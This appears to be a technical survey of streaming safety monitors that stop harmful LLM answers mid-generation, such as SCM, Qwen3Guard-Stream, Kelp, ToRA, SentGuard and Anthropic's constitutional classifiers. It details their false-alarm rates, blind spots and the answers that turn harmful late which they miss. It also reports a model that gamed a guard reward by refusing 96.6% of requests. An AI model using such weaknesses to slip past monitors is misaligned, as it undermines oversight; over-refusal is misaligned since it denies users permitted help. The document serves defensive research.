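| 0.5B | 3.2% / 12.4% | 5.5% / 9.4% | 95.7 / 88.8 |
| 1.5B | 1.9% / 20.8% | 1.7% / 1.3% | 98.2 / 87.8 |
| 7B | 6.7% / 36.8% | 7.7% / 1.6% | 92.8 / 78.6 |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising harmful answers and one for recognising harmless ones, here multiplied by 100. The 7B detector passed 93.3% of harmless answers when it read them in full, but only 63.2% when it judged them as they were being written.

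In Li and colleagues' tests, the two larger detectors missed very few harmful answers but interrupted a great many harmless ones. This differs from the problem Li and colleagues describe, which is that ordinary detectors stop harmful answers too late because they judge complete text better. *Kelp* (2025), which introduces another streaming guard, gives a likely reason for the mistaken interruptions: a guard trained only on the last token learns to be right only at the end, because nothing in its training penalises a bad score halfway through.

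The 7B detector may also have been reacting to the request. On the team's data, a check that ignored the answer and flagged every reply to a harmful prompt would pass 62.5% of harmless answers, catch 98.8% of harmful ones and have a macro F1 of 78.3. The detector's figures were 63.2%, 98.4% and 78.6. The similarity could be a coincidence, but Lenin and colleagues found such a shortcut in an early version of their own guard. Given pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

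### How false alarms add up

If a detector wrongly flags each harmless token with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance that it flags a harmless answer of $n$ tokens at least once is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

This gives the earlier figure of 39% for a 500-token answer and an error rate of 0.1% per token. For a 3,000-token answer, the chance rises to 95%. Keeping the chance at 5% for 500 tokens requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 tokens. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure for monitors that watch for endless repetition. In their baseline of random alarms, flagging about one token in 10,000 interrupted 5% of healthy answers.

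Checking less often helps only if each check is accurate enough. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes a hypothetical monitor that checks each step of a chain of reasoning and wrongly flags 5% of valid steps. After five checks, only 77.4% of valid chains would remain uninterrupted.

In practice, a detector's errors within an answer are not independent. The prefix at token 201 is the prefix at token 200 with one token added, so a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge the other. The cause of an error can also last for the whole answer. Lenin and colleagues describe false alarms caused by a sensitive topic, a harmful-sounding prompt, or an innocent use of an alarming word, such as "coke" for the drink. The word may raise the detector's score only briefly, but the topic and the prompt are still present at every later token.

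A detector can interrupt far fewer answers when its false flags cluster. Suppose it makes 500 wrong flags across 1,000 harmless answers of 500 tokens each, which is again an error rate of 0.1%. If the flags fall independently, they interrupt about 390 answers. If they come in runs of 50, they interrupt at most ten. But those interruptions are harder to prevent, because waiting for a second or a fourth flag doesn't help when 50 arrive in a row. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures the average length of false-alarm runs, to separate passing noise from systematic error. An operator can't work out how many answers a monitor will interrupt from its error rate per token, and has to count the interruptions on whole answers.

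### FineHarm and its word labels

To train a detector on prefixes, Li and colleagues needed to know which parts of an answer were harmful. They built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers, in four steps:

1. They took 29,564 harmless and 8,338 harmful answers from the dataset behind WildGuard. They then had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 write more answers, which three existing moderation tools labelled by majority vote. This brought the harmful answers to 14,064.
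2. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless.
3. The team kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if it had none.
4. In each harmful sentence, software marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. All other words count as harmless.

The last step is crude. In the invented instruction "Heat the mixture in a glass bowl", from a bomb recipe, the rule marks "heat", "mixture", "glass" and "bowl" as harmful, though the same words are harmless in a cake recipe. It also marks words that come before any harm has appeared. In "Buy fertiliser at a garden centre and turn it into a bomb", it marks "fertiliser", although the text up to "centre" is ordinary gardening advice. Such labels could train a monitor to anticipate harm, but they could also train it to interrupt harmless gardening advice.

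The team acknowledges that the rule may miss nuances. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, is more critical. It reports that a manual inspection of FineHarm found "substantial noise" in the word labels, and it argues that harm often depends on context, so a single token may have no stable label.

Li and colleagues chose the parts-of-speech rule after trying three others on the 1.5B monitor. One had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the answer became harmless, then marked the deleted words as harmful, and scored a macro F1 of 92.8. Another marked words to which an uncensored model assigned a much higher or lower probability than a safety-trained one did, and scored 89.9. Giving every token the label of the whole answer scored 95.4, against 97.9 for the chosen rule. The parts-of-speech labels cut false alarms from 5.7% to 2.1%, but most of the performance is possible without them.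 These scores measure only verdicts on answers, so they don't show whether the monitor flags the right words.

### The training objective

SCM has two scoring layers on top of the language model. The token scorer gives each token $i$ a probability $c_i$ of being harmful, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The holistic scorer reads the hidden state at the last token and gives a probability $c_{\text{hol}}$ that the whole answer is harmful. Training adjusts the entire network to reduce a loss with three parts:

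$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts.

The token loss, $L_{\text{tok}}$, compares each token's score, $c_i$, with its label in FineHarm. For a token labeled harmful, the loss is $-\ln c_i$, which is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. For a token labeled harmless, it is $-\ln(1-c_i)$. When the team removed the token loss by setting $\alpha$ to zero, the monitor raised frequent false alarms.

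The **whole-answer loss** $L_{\text{hol}}$ applies the same formula to $c_{\text{hol}}$ and the label of the complete answer. Both scorers share one network, which is meant to make the hidden states at early tokens carry some information about how the answer is likely to turn out.

**Logical consistency loss.** $L_{\text{logic}}$ penalises the monitor for calling an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it. If $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score in the answer, the loss is

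$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\ln\bigl(1 - c_{\text{hol}}(1-c_{\text{tok}})\bigr)$$

If we treat the two judgements as independent, the product $c_{\text{hol}}(1-c_{\text{tok}})$ is the probability that the answer is harmful but none of its tokens is. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.95 and the highest token score is 0.10, the loss is 1.93. Raising that token score to 0.90 reduces the loss to 0.10.

Li and colleagues also want every token in a harmless answer to count as harmless, but this formula barely enforces that. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.05 and one token scores 0.95, the formula gives a loss of only 0.0025. Preventing false alarms therefore depends almost entirely on the token loss.

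The team's tests fit this reading. Removing the consistency loss from the 7B monitor raised missed detections from 2.8% to 7.6% and lowered false alarms from 2.3% to 0.7%. The 0.5B monitor shifted the same way, but the 1.5B monitor got worse on both measures. Removing the whole-answer loss raised the 7B monitor's missed detections to 18.6%. A lower alarm threshold might catch some of these misses.

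### Stopping after *k* harmful tokens

In use, the operator discards the holistic scorer and keeps the token scorer. A token counts as harmful if its score reaches a threshold $\theta$, and the software stops the answer at the first token $i$ where

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \ge k$$

The sum is the number of harmful tokens so far, whether or not they are adjacent. The team chose $k=4$ for all three sizes, with thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7.

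A larger $k$ reduces false alarms but misses more harmful answers. As $k$ rose from 1 to 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Given the share of FineHarm answers that are harmful, this implies that false alarms fell from roughly 15% of harmless answers to 1.5%. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for filtering children's content and a larger one for customer service.

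The choice of $k$ also affects the comparison with ordinary detectors. The team tried values of $k$ up to 10 and thresholds up to 0.9, and the best settings for the ordinary 1.5B and 7B detectors were the strictest of these. Stricter settings might have reduced these detectors' false alarms, so the gap between them and SCM may be smaller than published.

Because the count never goes down, a fixed $k$ gives less protection against false alarms as answers get longer. The table shows the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer, assuming independent errors on 0.1% of tokens.

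| Flags needed (*k*) | 500 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 95% |
| 2 | 9% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 10 | Almost never | 0.1% |

Harmless answers in FineHarm average about 216 words, so the test barely measures false alarms on long ones. A monitor with $k=4$ can never stop a harmful answer of three tokens. Lenin and colleagues avoid this by raising an alarm for one token with a score of at least 0.975, or for two consecutive tokens with scores of at least 0.70. They point out that the weakness barely affects test scores because very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets.

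### How well it works

| SCM | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.9% | 4.8% | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 2.1% | 2.0% | 97.9 |
| 7B | 2.3% | 2.8% | 97.5 |

The two smaller monitors nearly match ordinary detectors of the same size that read the complete answer. The 7B monitor does better than the ordinary 7B detector, but that detector was unusually weak, scoring 5.4 points below the ordinary 1.5B one.

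SCM clearly does more than judge the prompt. A monitor that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have a false alarm rate of 37.5% on FineHarm, because that share of its harmless answers respond to harmful prompts. Training on prefixes therefore seems to fix most of the problem, at least on this dataset. *SentGuard* (2026) takes a related approach and adds training on prefixes that end at a sentence boundary.

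SCM also needs less computation than an ordinary detector, because it processes each new token once instead of rereading the prefix at each check. In the paper's timings, scoring a token took slightly less time than generating one with a model of the same size, so the monitor can run one token behind the model without slowing it down. A monitor as large as the model would still roughly double the computation, which makes the 0.5B version attractive.

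### How far the results carry over

The same process labelled FineHarm's training and test answers, so a monitor can score well by learning to reproduce those labels, including the wrong ones. Schirmer and colleagues, who later combined the 1.5B monitor's signal with a calibrated threshold, attribute the monitor's near-perfect detection on FineHarm to its training on the same dataset. The test is also fairly easy. ToxDectRoBERTa, an older toxicity classifier, reached a macro F1 of 96.9 on complete answers after training on FineHarm.

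The filtering probably made the task easier. The team started with 29,564 harmless answers and kept 16,245. The only filter it describes removed harmless answers containing a sentence labelled harmful, and it told the labelling model to mark "sensitive" sentences as well. If that filter explains the whole drop, it removed 45% of the harmless answers, probably the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

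Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in the dataset respond to a harmless prompt, which leaves about 16 in the test set. If SCM missed all of them, its missed detection rate would rise by little more than one percentage point.

Macro F1 fell to between 64 and 71 on two outside datasets. The 7B monitor missed 57% of the harmful examples in ToxicChat, which is drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and fewer than half of the examples it flagged were harmful. Li and colleagues report that even a detector trained on ToxicChat reached a macro F1 of only 72.1. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for testing hate speech detectors, the monitor missed 31% of harmful examples and flagged 25% of harmless ones.

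Ordinary traffic would also contain far fewer harmful answers than FineHarm, where they make up about 44% of the total. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the 7B monitor would catch 97 of them and interrupt about 226 harmless answers. Only 30% of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 97% on the test set.

### How early it stops

SCM caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them after 18%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words. About a third of the words in these answers are labeled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly, so a user watching the text appear could have seen roughly 25 harmful words before SCM stopped the answer.

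De Negri and colleagues point out that such figures measure how much of the answer the monitor read, not whether the harm had already begun. Stopping at 18% is early if the harmful instructions start at 20%, but late if they start with the first word. The stop could also be a false alarm that was right by luck, if the monitor reacted to harmless opening text in an answer that later turned harmful.

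Ant Group's researchers built a test, SingStreamBench, that includes answers that start safely and turn harmful later. They tested Qwen3Guard-Stream but not SCM. Qwen3Guard-Stream's AUC for whole answers was about 0.99 on FineHarm and between 0.92 and 0.94 on the larger version of SingStreamBench. Although Ant Group also develops a competing guard, the drop suggests that a high score on FineHarm doesn't guarantee good performance when harm appears later. Training a monitor for such answers calls for labels that show where the harm starts. The Qwen team obtained these labels by having a model continue each prefix.

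## Qwen3Guard-Stream and the cheaper designs that followed

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that reads an answer while a chat model writes it, and grades every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team released it in September 2025 in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the team found where the harm began in each training answer, a method that took far more computation than the word rule behind FineHarm.

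### From hidden states to an alarm

The guard is a Qwen3 language model with added classification heads, small layers that turn a hidden state into probabilities. If $h$ is the hidden state at the newest token, the heads compute

$$x = \text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}h), \qquad y_{\text{risk}} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}x), \qquad y_{\text{cat}} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{cat}}x)$$

Training sets the numbers in the matrices $W$. LayerNorm rescales the values, and softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. $y_{\text{risk}}$ holds the probabilities for the three grades, and $y_{\text{cat}}$ holds those for the categories of harm. Separate heads grade the user's prompt at its last token, so the operator can stop the exchange before the answer begins.

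The software flags an answer only when the guard labels two successive tokens unsafe or controversial. If the guard misjudged one harmless token in a thousand, independently, this rule would cut the chance of interrupting a harmless 500-token answer from 39% to about 0.05%. The rule helps much less when the guard misjudges many harmless tokens in a row.

### Labels from continued prefixes

The team started with answers already labelled unsafe or controversial and looked for the token at which each one turned harmful:

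1. Software cuts the answer after each token, and several language models continue each prefix to a complete answer.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version for finished answers, grades the results. A token passes this step if at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial. The team chose this threshold because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot.
3. A large general-purpose model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads only the prefix and judges whether it is already unsafe. Its instructions tell it not to predict what comes next.
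4. The first token that passes both tests marks the start of the harm. Earlier tokens count as safe, while this token and all later ones get the label of the whole answer.

The judge is needed because a harmless prefix can have mostly harmful continuations. For example, a user might ask how to break into a car, and the answer might begin, "Cars have several kinds of lock." If nine out of ten continuations go on to explain how to force a lock, the prefix passes the 85% test. But that sentence wouldn't help anyone steal a car, and a guard trained to flag it might interrupt ordinary answers about locks. The continuations depend on the request and the tendencies of the models that generate them, as well as on the prefix.

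This procedure takes a lot of compute. With ten continuations per prefix, labeling one 200-token training answer would require generating 2,000 completions and grading each with Qwen3Guard-Gen. Mistakes by Qwen3Guard-Gen or the judge can also end up in the labels.

### How much accuracy the guard loses by not waiting

The table compares average F1 scores on the seven English sets of answers, using the better of the strict and loose modes on each dataset.

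| Size | Finished answers (Gen) | Streaming (Stream) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.0 | 79.2 | 2.8 |
| 4B | 83.7 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| 8B | 83.9 | 81.1 | 2.8 |

The Qwen team describes the loss as about two points, but it ranges from 1.8 to 3.6 points across the team's English, Chinese and multilingual tests of answers. In strict mode, the 8B guard loses less than a point on BeaverTails but 4.6 points on XSTest, where the opening of an answer to an alarming but harmless question may look worse than the whole answer.

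The team also tested whether the guard flags harmful content at the right place. Annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each answer, because people rarely agree on the exact token. In nearly 86% of 813 answers, the guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence. Another 569 samples included a reasoning trace, the often long and untidy text that a model writes before its final answer. The guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of these samples.

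Every sample in this test contained harm, so the test could not measure false alarms. The team had also removed samples on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the test easier. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) reran the 0.6B guard on the same 813 answers with thresholds that limited false alarms on a separate set of safe answers. With a limit of 5%, the guard caught 84.7% of the harmful answers, and its first flag was in the unsafe passage in 77.1%. With a limit of 1%, these figures fell to 61.0% and 43.3%. An operator who can tolerate few interruptions should therefore expect worse results than the 86% suggests.

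### What re-reading costs

An operator could get early verdicts from an ordinary guard by giving it the whole prefix again at regular intervals. If the answer has $n$ tokens and the guard checks it every $c$ tokens, the guard processes

$$c + 2c + \dots + n = \frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{n}{c}+1\right)$$

tokens. For a 1,024-token answer checked every 32 tokens, this comes to 16,896 tokens in 32 checks. Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once, so it needs only 1,024. For a 4,096-token answer, the ordinary guard would process 264,192 tokens, or 64.5 times as many as the answer contains. The Qwen team's timings follow the same pattern, although software that stores the guard's earlier computation could avoid much of the repetition.

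Qwen3Guard-Stream is still a second model that has to run alongside the chat model. When Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the 0.6B guard with a chat model of the same size on one graphics processor, output fell from 336 to 181 tokens per second. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, the guard used roughly 2 GiB of additional memory. The relative slowdown would be smaller with a large chat model, but a phone or laptop may have little capacity to spare.

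### Rolling back and trying again

The Qwen team connected its 4B guard to CARE, a framework that can repair a flagged answer instead of ending it. CARE holds back the latest 40 tokens. When the guard flags the text, CARE removes the recent part, steers the model to reflect on the problem, and lets it continue from before the removed text. It can retry up to five times.

The team tried this on Qwen3-4B with prompts from WildJailbreak, most of them designed to draw out harmful answers. Two models judged the results.

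| | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Quality score | Extra tokens of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no guard | 47.5% | 64.7% | 50.0 | – |
| Direct answers, with rollback | 85.7% | 95.7% | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| With reasoning, no guard | 43.8% | 59.0% | 58.1 | – |
| With reasoning, with rollback | 72.0% | 88.9% | 67.8 | 101.0 |

The Qwen judge in this table, which also scored quality, is a later version of the model that confirmed the guard's training labels, so it might overlook the same kinds of harm as the guard. WildGuard was not used in the labelling and also showed gains of about 30 percentage points in both settings, so shared errors cannot explain the whole improvement. The judges' ratings differ more on the harm that remains. For direct answers with rollback, one judge rates 14.3% as unsafe and the other 4.3%.

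At the speed in OpenAI's streaming example, 70 extra tokens take about 0.4 seconds. This is an average over mostly hostile prompts, and ordinary users would trigger far fewer rollbacks.

The results do not show how often the model avoided being flagged by refusing to help, which was a problem in another experiment in the same report. When the team trained Qwen3-4B with the guard's approval as its only reward, the Qwen judge rated 99.7% of direct answers safe, but the refusal rate rose to 96.6%. Adding a reward for helpfulness reduced refusals to 5.3%, with 86.5% of answers safe. That is about as safe as rollback and adds no delay, but the operator has to retrain the model.

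### What the later designs change

Several teams have since tried to reduce the overhead of the extra model, the labeling effort, or both. Kelp, from another group at Alibaba, reads the hidden states of the model that is writing the answer. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a method without token labels that looks for warning signs inside a guard built for finished answers. HaloGuard 2.0 is a small separate guard with a different source of labels. *Run One, Get Two* introduces ToRA, which runs the safety check inside the chat model's own computation. SentGuard waits for complete sentences.

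The table gives F1 scores on two datasets used to evaluate most of these designs. Fang and colleagues measured Kelp's scores, and the other scores come from each design's developers.

| Design | What has to run beside the chat model | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B) | A 4B guard | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| Kelp | A head with 20 million parameters | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| NExT-Guard | An 8B guard and a feature extractor | 81.2 | 82.9 |
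| HaloGuard 2.0 | A 0.8B guard | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| ToRA | An adapter with 2.4 million parameters | 85.6 | 82.3 |

None of the newer designs is clearly more accurate than Qwen3Guard-Stream in this comparison, but they reach similar scores with different amounts of compute. The comparison omits SentGuard because its published F1 scores are for complete answers, and SafeRLHF because teams appear to use different versions of it.

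### Using the model that is already running

The chat model computes a hidden state for every token anyway, so a check that reads these states doesn't need a second language model. *Kelp* adds a head that compresses each state and keeps a memory of the evidence so far. The main update is

$$s_t = (1-z)\,s_{t-1} + z\,\hat{s}_t$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $\hat{s}_t$ is the new evidence and $z$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1 that depends on both. In a simplified example with single numbers, the memory is 0.2 and the new evidence is 0.9. With $z = 0.8$, the memory jumps to 0.76, but with $z = 0.1$ it rises only to 0.27. Kelp can therefore react quickly to a clear sign of harm and slowly to an ambiguous word.

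Training needs only one label per answer. The loss pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards "safe" and those of the last ten towards the answer's label, and it penalizes jumps or drops in the scores in between. This assumes that answers start harmless, which is often false. Lenin and colleagues found that 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers in their first training set were harmful from the first token.

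Even so, the loss makes a large difference. With an ordinary loss, Kelp's memory judged finished answers to WildGuard prompts well, with an F1 score of 0.84, but it scored only 0.51 when any token could trigger an alarm. The new loss raised the second score to 0.83.

Running Kelp increased the time to write 1,024 tokens by about 2%, from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds. In another test, replacing each flagged answer with a refusal cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, while a general helpfulness score fell from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. The replacement protects users only if they have not yet seen the harmful text.

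Kelp needs access to hidden states, so customers of a closed model cannot add it themselves. It also works best when trained on answers from the model it will monitor. A head trained on Qwen3-14B worked almost as well on Qwen3-8B, but one trained on Llama 3.1 did noticeably worse.

ToRA shares more of the chat model's computation. When a device generates text for one user, it has to load the model's weights from memory for every token but does little arithmetic with them. ToRA uses the idle computing capacity to run a second path through the top half of the model, with small adjustments trained for safety. Its software loads each shared weight once for both paths, and the second path reuses the stored computation for earlier tokens. The second path never feeds back into the first, so it doesn't change the model's output.

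Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard-Stream and with SingProbe, a small classifier from Ant Group that runs on the chat model's hidden states. They used Qwen3-0.6B as the chat model in every case, and the detection results are for the 813 answers from the Qwen team's test.

| | Average F1, eight sets of answers | Caught at a 5% false alarm limit | Median delay after harm begins | Extra time per token | Extra memory |
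|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (0.6B) | 80.4 | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB |
| SingProbe | 77.6 | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 1.6% | 6.3 MiB |
| ToRA | 81.4 | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 3.5% | 9.3 MiB |

ToRA is about as accurate as the separate guard with a small fraction of the computation. Its delay may be shorter partly because it raises an alarm after one token above the threshold, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two. On safe answers from BeaverTails, ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream both exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms, with rates above 8%, while SingProbe stayed just below it.

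The speed advantage applies to a device that serves one person. A company's server generates text for many users at once and has less idle capacity, so the extra path would probably slow it down more. Zibakhsh and colleagues also tested accuracy on only one very small model.

ToRA does not remove the work of labelling either. The team used Qwen3Guard-Stream to find where each unsafe training answer became harmful, so ToRA depends indirectly on labels from continued prefixes. Without labels inside the answer, ToRA caught only 19.9% of harmful answers at the 5% limit, although its F1 score on finished answers was almost the same.

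### Avoiding labels from continuations

Fang and colleagues argue that a guard that judges finished answers must already encode signs of danger as it processes the text, since its final verdict depends on them. They look for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as violence.

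To choose the useful ones, software runs complete safe and unsafe answers through Qwen3Guard-Gen and records each feature's highest value in each answer. The score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation in each group. If a feature averages 3.0 on unsafe answers and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.25, its score is 2.0. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each new token, it multiplies their current values by these scores, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

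The method needs labels for complete answers but not for individual tokens. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because developers can use a published autoencoder, although they mention training one when describing their experiments. The operator also has to run the 8B guard throughout the answer.

NExT-Guard's reported lead in accuracy is doubtful. It averages 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming guard. That lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scores 88.8 and the same rival scores 63.7. The mismatch between versions of SafeRLHF could explain this gap, since the rivals' scores are similar to those in the Qwen team's report, while 88.8 is similar to the higher scores in later papers.

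On prompts, NExT-Guard averages 90.8 across three datasets, while the best rival streaming guard averages 84.4. However, the Qwen3Guard scores in this comparison are close to those the Qwen team reports for loose mode. In strict mode, Qwen's 4B streaming guard averages 90.7 on the same datasets, only 0.1 below NExT-Guard.

The timing result is more useful. Annotators marked the harmful tokens in 300 answers where the harm was easy to locate. The positions of NExT-Guard's first flags were distributed much like the true starting points, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and Li and colleagues' SCM tended to flag earlier. This fits poorly with the Qwen team's figure of 86%, though the two tests used different answers and different units of marking. Fang and colleagues compared distributions, so a match doesn't prove that NExT-Guard found the right place in each answer.

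Lenin and colleagues studied early flags more directly while building HaloGuard 2.0, using the matched pairs that had shown their first guard was judging the prompt. In each of the 332 pairs, one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first guard flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which a guard that read the answers but made random mistakes would sometimes do. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Judging the prompt had worked in training because nearly all the unsafe answers in the training data were harmful from the start.

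To correct the problem, the team generated about 106,000 new answers. It paired each safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in length and vocabulary. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. The team generated the safe and harmful parts of these answers separately, so it knew where the harm started without sampling continuations. The pairing mattered because, without it, the guard had learned to classify whole topics as safe. This happened in an earlier attempt, when the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. False alarms halved, but recall dropped by 17 points.

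The released guard averages the parameters of the original and corrected models. It can produce a verdict for every prefix of an answer in a single pass, since each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. Its average F1 on the six datasets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, compared with 81.0 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the team chose the alarm thresholds on half of the data and tested on the other half, the score was 83.3, though the training data still drew on errors from both halves.

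Averaging the two models improved F1 but made them worse at finding harm in the middle of an answer. In an earlier round of development, the corrected model alone found the start of the harm in 72.6% of cases, compared with 47.6% for the average of the two. The released guard also misses 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 answers at once. That figure divides a step of 23.7 milliseconds among the 64 answers, so each answer gets only about 42 verdicts per second. A chat model that writes 180 tokens per second would write faster than the guard could check unless the guard read several tokens per step. The team expects that better software could shorten the step considerably when the guard monitors a single answer.

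### Checking sentences instead of tokens

*SentGuard* (June 2026) argues that token-by-token verdicts are unstable because an unfinished sentence is often ambiguous. "You can kill" might continue with "the process from the task manager" or with instructions for a murder. Its software collects tokens into a full sentence and shows it only after the guard has approved the text so far. Meanwhile, the chat model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer.

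The team fine-tuned a 4B Qwen3 model on StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. The team sampled unsafe answers most heavily around the first harmful sentence. The table shows the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences and the share of safe answers wrongly flagged at any point.

| Dataset | Caught: SentGuard | Caught: Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | False alarms: SentGuard | False alarms: Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) |
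|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

SentGuard catches harm earlier on every dataset, usually with a similar or lower false alarm rate. It has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data came from the same source, but that does not explain its large lead on WildGuardTest.

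However, the two sentences are counted from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so some of these detections may be premature. SentGuard's F1 score on complete WildGuardTest answers is 80.0. Given its false alarm rate of at most 4.5%, it catches at most about 82% of the harmful answers when it reads them in full, compared with 88.7% after two sentences. Unless the two tests treated borderline verdicts differently, the guard flags some answers after two sentences but passes them when it reads them in full. In those cases, it may be reacting to the request.

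The two guards also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't settle whether checking sentences is better than checking tokens. A version of SentGuard that was trained only on complete answers but still checked sentence by sentence caught 61.3% of harmful WildGuardTest answers within two sentences. Adding partial answers to the training data raised this to 88.7%. Much of SentGuard's advantage therefore comes from training on partial answers, which a token-level guard can also do.

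Waiting for a full sentence before checking it adds little delay if the chat model keeps writing during the check. The team estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the chat model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Checking one piece while the model writes the next adds 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, and about 103 milliseconds at 320. The software splits text at punctuation, so the pieces average only ten tokens and many are shorter than an ordinary sentence.

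SentGuard evaluates the whole prefix at every check, which adds computation. Without stored results from earlier checks, it would process 1,360 tokens for a 160-token answer and about 53,000 for a 1,024-token answer, three times as many as an ordinary guard that re-reads the prefix every 32 tokens. The 36-millisecond estimate comes from short answers, and checks would take longer as the prefix grows. For long answers, an operator could keep the sentence buffer but use a guard that processes each token once, and release each sentence when its last token has passed.

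## Online checks in use on Claude and Gemini

Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have both described checks they built for their own users' traffic. These checks are much narrower than open guards such as Qwen3Guard-Stream. Anthropic's original system targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's targets help with cyberattacks, and neither checks whether an answer is true.

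Anthropic and Google both train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The online checks are a second defense against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around that training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need help with many separate steps to make a weapon.

### From written rules to training data

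Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe guards whose policy is a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks help with making restricted chemicals, for example, and explicitly allows school chemistry. The team turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A model without safety training wrote prompts for the categories in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
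2. Another model filtered out any refusals.
3. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques, while a language model generated new attacks.
4. The team added harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false alarms.

The developers can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, which is faster than collecting them by hand. But someone first has to think of the danger, as with the guards for finished answers.

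### Scoring a reply as it streams

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned from Claude models. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as it streams and estimates, at each token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If this probability passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

Each training reply has only one label, $y$, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss compares this label with the score $p_t$ after every token:

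$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

$L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same logarithmic penalty that Li and colleagues used for SCM's token scores. $L_{\text{next}}$ keeps training the network to predict the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. At the start of training, $p_t$ is the score at token $t$ alone. The team gradually replaced it with the highest score so far, because one high score ends the reply and later low scores can't restore it. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the reply's final score is 0.7.

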